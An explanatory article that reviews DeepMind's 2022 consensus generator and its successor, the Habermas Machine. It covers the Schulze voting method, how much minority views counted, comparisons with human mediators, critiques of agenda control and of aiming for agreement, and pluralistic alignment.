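The system probably didn't usually copy one member's opinion, because it would then have struggled to beat the best opinions 65% of the time. Bakker and colleagues' slides include a statement on speed limits that combines several views. Two members thought the current limits were mostly fine, and one of them wanted better enforcement in built-up areas. A third wanted lower limits because fast driving wastes fuel and pollutes. The model proposed keeping the limits, enforcing them more strictly near schools, and teaching people how speed affects fuel use and pollution. This is a recognisable compromise, although the third member got a public information campaign instead of lower limits. Unlike the house-price example, which was random, this one was chosen for a talk.

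Bakker and colleagues use "consensus" loosely in their measures. As in the smoking example, someone can still disagree with the statement that has the highest average. They acknowledged in the appendix that "consent" might be a better word for the share of members who agreed. A strict measure would require unanimity, but one stubborn member could then block every statement.

Chooi and colleagues argue that the meaning of finding common ground "is not well-defined" when a voting rule picks the statement, and they propose a standard between these two. A coalition can veto a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it, and smaller coalitions need a larger share. In the strictest version, one member of a group of five can veto a statement only if they prefer more than 80% of the possible statements to it. The fourth member might have met that condition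 if most of the alternatives were less generous with subsidies, but probably not if most of them supported subsidies just as strongly. A dissenter's power to veto therefore depends on which statements count as possible, and when a language model supplies them, it depends partly on the kinds of statements the model tends to write.

### The limits the authors stated

Bakker and colleagues acknowledged that all their participants were crowd workers in the UK. The questions were also about British policy, and the team had removed those most likely to provoke extreme views. Participants pressed the button for reporting harmful content only nine times, and said they had done so by mistake each time. This is reassuring about the questions the team kept, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle the ones they removed.

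The groups were also small. The generator has to process everyone's opinion at once, which becomes impractical with thousands of people. A slide on larger groups cites research on summarising books in stages, which suggests that a model could summarise batches of opinions first. The experiments didn't test this, and the summaries could easily omit a view held by only a few people.

The system does not check facts. Participants wrote without looking anything up, and the reward model was trained to predict what people agree with, so it does not penalize popular falsehoods. The model can also add claims that no participant made. On house prices, the small fine-tuned version wrote that subsidies would reduce the number of empty properties, which nobody in the group had mentioned.

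The authors also warned that ratings of quality may partly reflect agreement. If so, some well-written statements of minority positions may have been left out of the training data. In the test that left out people's opinions, agreement fell without a similar fall in quality ratings. That offers some reassurance, but it can't show that people generally judged quality separately from agreement.

Finally, the researchers were concerned that someone could misuse a claimed consensus, for example to make a policy look more widely supported than it is or to pressure people who still disagree. The results give some reason for this concern. In 59% of the divisive rounds, the main system produced no statement that everyone even somewhat agreed with, yet its statements could still begin with "We believe". Publishing the members' ratings next to the statement would show the disagreement.

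## The Habermas Machine and the debate over pluralistic alignment

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described a successor to the 2022 system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who, as they summarize him, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Seven of the twelve authors also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Glaese is not among the twelve, though the acknowledgements thank an "M. Glaese", presumably her, along with Aslanides and McAleese.

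Much of the design stayed the same. A fine-tuned Chinchilla still writes 16 candidate statements, and a reward model, now with only 1.4 billion parameters, still predicts how each member would react to each one. The main changes were to how the system combines those predictions and what happens after the group sees a statement.

### From scores to a vote

The Habermas Machine turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the 16 candidate statements, then uses the rankings to run a simulated election. Because it keeps only the order of each person's preferences, it avoids the comparison between people that Tessler and colleagues questioned in their 2026 retrospective. The unknown constants that could distort the Nash and Rawlsian rules therefore don't affect the result.

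The election uses the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze developed in 1997. It compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose seven people rank three statements:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
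| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. To settle this, the Schulze method also counts indirect wins. If $d(X,Y)$ is the number of people who prefer $X$ to $Y$, a chain of wins leading from one statement to another is only as strong as its weakest step, and the strength of $X$ against $Y$ is that of the best chain:

$$p(X,Y)=\max_{\text{chains from }X\text{ to }Y}\ \min_{\text{steps in the chain}} d$$

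A reaches C through B with strength 5, while C reaches A with strength 4. A also reaches B with strength 5, while B reaches A, through C, with strength only 4. A therefore wins, which in effect sets aside the narrowest majority in the circle, the one for C over A.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons for choosing the Schulze method. First, it is fairly robust to tactical voting, which matters because the participants' own rankings go through the same method. Second, exact copies of a statement don't hurt each other's chances. Sixteen drafts from one model can include several near-copies, and if people could vote only for their favourite, these would split the vote and a less popular statement might win.

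Because the Schulze method ignores strength of preference, it can favour a lukewarm majority over an adamant minority. Suppose five people would rate statement A at 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, and statement B at 5 each. The utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules all choose B. The Schulze method chooses A, because three people like it slightly better, even though the other two strongly object. If the ratings mean roughly the same thing for everyone, B is clearly the better consensus statement, but that comparison between people is doubtful, and the team avoided it by using the Schulze method.

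### Criticising the draft

In the 2022 study, the process ended when the group rated the statements. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, participants ranked several statements that had each won a separate simulated election, and the software returned the group's favourite. Each person then privately wrote a critique of that statement. The model used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft to write revised statements for another vote. Finally, participants chose between the best first draft and the best revision. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

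People's critiques show the system how they react to a particular compromise, which their first opinions can't reveal. The 2022 version lacked this information.

Participants preferred the revision 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the batch. They might have done so only because it came later and they had put work into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore had another 245 people write critiques and then compare revised statements with ones from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. The groups still ranked the revised statements higher, so the content of the critiques affected their preferences.

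### Against human mediators

The 2024 study compared the Habermas Machine with people who were trying to write a compromise, a test missing in 2022. The team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to be the mediator. Mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. Neither the mediators nor the machine could revise their statements after critiques.

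Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, a much narrower win than the 65% against the best individual opinions in 2022. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but found no reliable difference in whether they fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine can outperform a professional. Its speed advantage is clearer, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

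### Did people change their minds?

Like the 2022 study, the 2024 study measured what people thought of a statement, but it also recorded their position on the question before and after the session. The team calculated "group agreement" as the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20.

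Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides, the figure shifts by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one net switch for every five times a group discussed a question. In one batch, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough. However, these participants never talked to each other, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary conversation would have worked as well. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence on the questions where participants had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's. Tessler and colleagues thought the convergence might come from the process, in which a mediator consults each person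 privately and then proposes a text, rather than from anything particular to AI.

The closest thing to a field trial was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people representative of the UK by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Group agreement rose as before. There was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

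Separate groups could shift in the same direction because the arguments were good or because the model favoured one side. The team checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements favoured it. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive, so a small effect remains possible. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that a real one would include. Every group used the machine, so the team couldn't measure how people's views would have changed without it.

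### How much the minority counted

The team measured the minority's influence on the text of the group statements. They used software that represents any passage as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and drew a line through that space from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" on the question. This gave each opinion and group statement a position on the line. They then modelled a statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions.

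On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, in proportion to their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, these weights put the first drafts at 0.42 and the revisions at 0.28, which is nearer the middle but still on the majority's side.

This is good evidence that the machine did not generally ignore minorities, but the measure is rough. A text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how people had rated the question. The measure also captures how far a statement leans, and a statement could move towards the middle without including any of the minority's reasons.

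Chooi and colleagues object that the finding holds only on average, while the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian" and guarantees a minority nothing in any particular group. They imagine a model that produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, because the number of near-copies of the neutral statement doesn't affect the result. Under their proposal, the minority could block the insult, since its members prefer 99% of the alternatives. The machine could keep its simulated election and apply the Schulze method only to statements that survive such vetoes.

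The problem could grow with the size of the group. In their retrospective, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. People could inspect the result at every stage, an advantage over having one model summarise 1,000 opinions at once. But minority views could still be lost, and nobody has yet tested the scheme with the machine.

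### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some of the criticism comes from political theory and applies as much to the 2022 system as to its successor. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas wants people to enter a discussion open to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it, and has called consensus "unattainable". A discussion that ends in disagreement can still succeed, because people have tested their reasons against each other's. The machine's participants never do this because they write and vote alone, so any change in their views doesn't come from arguing with fellow citizens.

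Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2024, writing that a group statement need not express a single view and that people might endorse one as a fair record of "settled disagreement". That is possible in principle, and such a statement could be very useful. But they trained the system on how much people agreed with its statements, and they counted it as progress when more members took the same side, so little in the training encourages an honest report of a deadlock.

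The machine always returns a winning statement, but a statement can win the vote without everyone accepting it, as the 2022 results on divisive questions showed. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far when he writes that the design rules out ending without an agreement.

The objection that participants don't talk to each other is harder to answer. The researchers concede that private mediation loses the trust and empathy that can develop face to face, though it protects people from social pressure. One solution is to use the machine's draft to start a discussion. The 2022 method allows this, but neither study tested it.

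### The politics of the design

Palomo Hernández also argues that technical choices in these systems are political choices. He criticises the 2022 paper's utilitarian rule because, in his view, it treats people's preferences as fixed quantities to maximise, when deliberation should help them work out what to prefer. This is a fair criticism of the reward model, which predicts a person's reaction to a text from an opinion written before any discussion. It is partly out of date for the Habermas Machine, which uses the Schulze method and so doesn't maximise a sum of preferences. His broader point still holds, since choosing majority rule over the mean is also a political decision.

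He similarly complains that the questions came from the researchers and their language model, so the participants had no say in what they discussed. He acknowledges that this complaint applies to the experiments and not to the machine, which could work just as well on questions a community chose for itself.

One practical response is to let participants see and challenge how the system used their words. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution, regenerating the clause and checking what changes. This resembles the 2022 experiment that left out some members' opinions, except that it would run during a real deliberation and participants could dispute the result. The design has not yet been tested.

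### Who writes the options

However fair the vote, members of a group can vote only on the statements the model gives them. Blair and Larson argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this gives the language model "a new form of agenda control". The retrospective supports the factual basis of their argument, reporting that nothing in the Habermas Machine ensured a varied or representative set of drafts, beyond a check that the model did not repeat itself exactly.

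The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting that shows how much freedom the model has. The winning first draft mostly opposed compulsion and suggested that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout. No participant had proposed such investment. A good mediator might have done the same, but the group's final position did include a policy that came from the software.

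Blair and Larson's alternative brings the members' views in while the model is writing. They represent each member by a copy of a language model prompted with that person's opinion. As a base model proposes possible next words, the copies indicate how well each continuation suits their member, and the search keeps the versions that do best for the least satisfied one. To score a finished statement $X$ of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), they compute its perplexity for each member:

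$$\mathrm{PPL}_i(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(a_t)\right)$$

Here $\pi_i(a_t)$ is the probability that member $i$'s copy gives to the token $a_t$ after the ones before it. A perplexity of 3 means that the copy was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The statement's score is the highest perplexity of any member, so lower is better. These are the averages over three questions from the Habermas Machine's data:

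| Method | Model that wrote the text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search keeping the four best partial statements | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.87 |
| Search looking four tokens ahead | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | Chinchilla | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine's very poor score in the last row proves little, because Llama also did the scoring, and a model tends to assign higher probability to its own kind of prose than to another model's. Blair and Larson suggest this as a possible reason for the gap. The two search methods also had an advantage because they optimised the score itself. When Blair and Larson compared a similar score with 42 people's real ratings of statements about abortion, they called the correlation "still somewhat low". The method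 also does not remove agenda control altogether, because the base model still supplies the words that the search can choose from.

It is also unclear whether a mediator still needs special training. Tessler and colleagues found that their small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. That favours the 2022 approach of collecting ratings and fine-tuning on them. But Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and later models may well match the reward model. Repeating the comparison with a current model would be easy, since DeepMind has published the ratings.

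### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers now call the 2022 paper's problem pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems serve people with different values and opinions instead of one typical user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this. An Overton pluralistic model shows the range of reasonable views. A steerable one adopts whichever view the user asks for. A distributional one gives each answer about as often as a given population would.

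The group that discussed smoking at home had three members against a general ban and one in favour. An Overton answer would set out all their positions. A steerable model could write the best case for a ban when the third member asked for it. A distributional model would support a ban about a quarter of the time. The 2022 system wrote one statement, which allowed smoking at home and banned it in public places. That statement meets none of the three definitions, because it leaves out part of the range, takes no individual's side on request, and can't match a distribution with a single text. A minority weight of 0.29 doesn't change this, because blending two views in proportion produces a third view that perhaps nobody held.

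Some parts of the system come closer. The reward model is steerable in a limited sense, since it scores a statement from the standpoint of whichever opinion it receives but can't write from that standpoint. The set of 16 drafts could be distributional. According to the retrospective, the drafts should ideally mirror the balance of opinion in the group, but the generator was not trained to do this.

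Blair and Larson's paper also describes a method that chooses a statement by lottery instead of settling on a single text, with probabilities that maximise the Nash product of everyone's expected benefit. Suppose for simplicity that the three opponents care only about getting a statement against the ban and the supporter only about getting one for it. If the lottery picks a statement against the ban with probability $p$, the product is $p^3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=3/4$, matching the group's three-to-one split. In general, the method also ensures that no subgroup could make some of its members better off and none worse off by taking its proportional share of the probability and allocating it differently. But a group that needs one policy on smoking must still accept whichever statement the lottery picks.

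A joint statement serves a different purpose from the three kinds of pluralism, which describe how a model can answer many people who don't need to agree on a single answer. When a group must settle on one text, some views will not prevail, and Bakker and colleagues' 2022 method tried to choose that text by predicting how each member would react. It is closer to the "jury-pluralistic" tests proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, which explicitly model different people's ratings.
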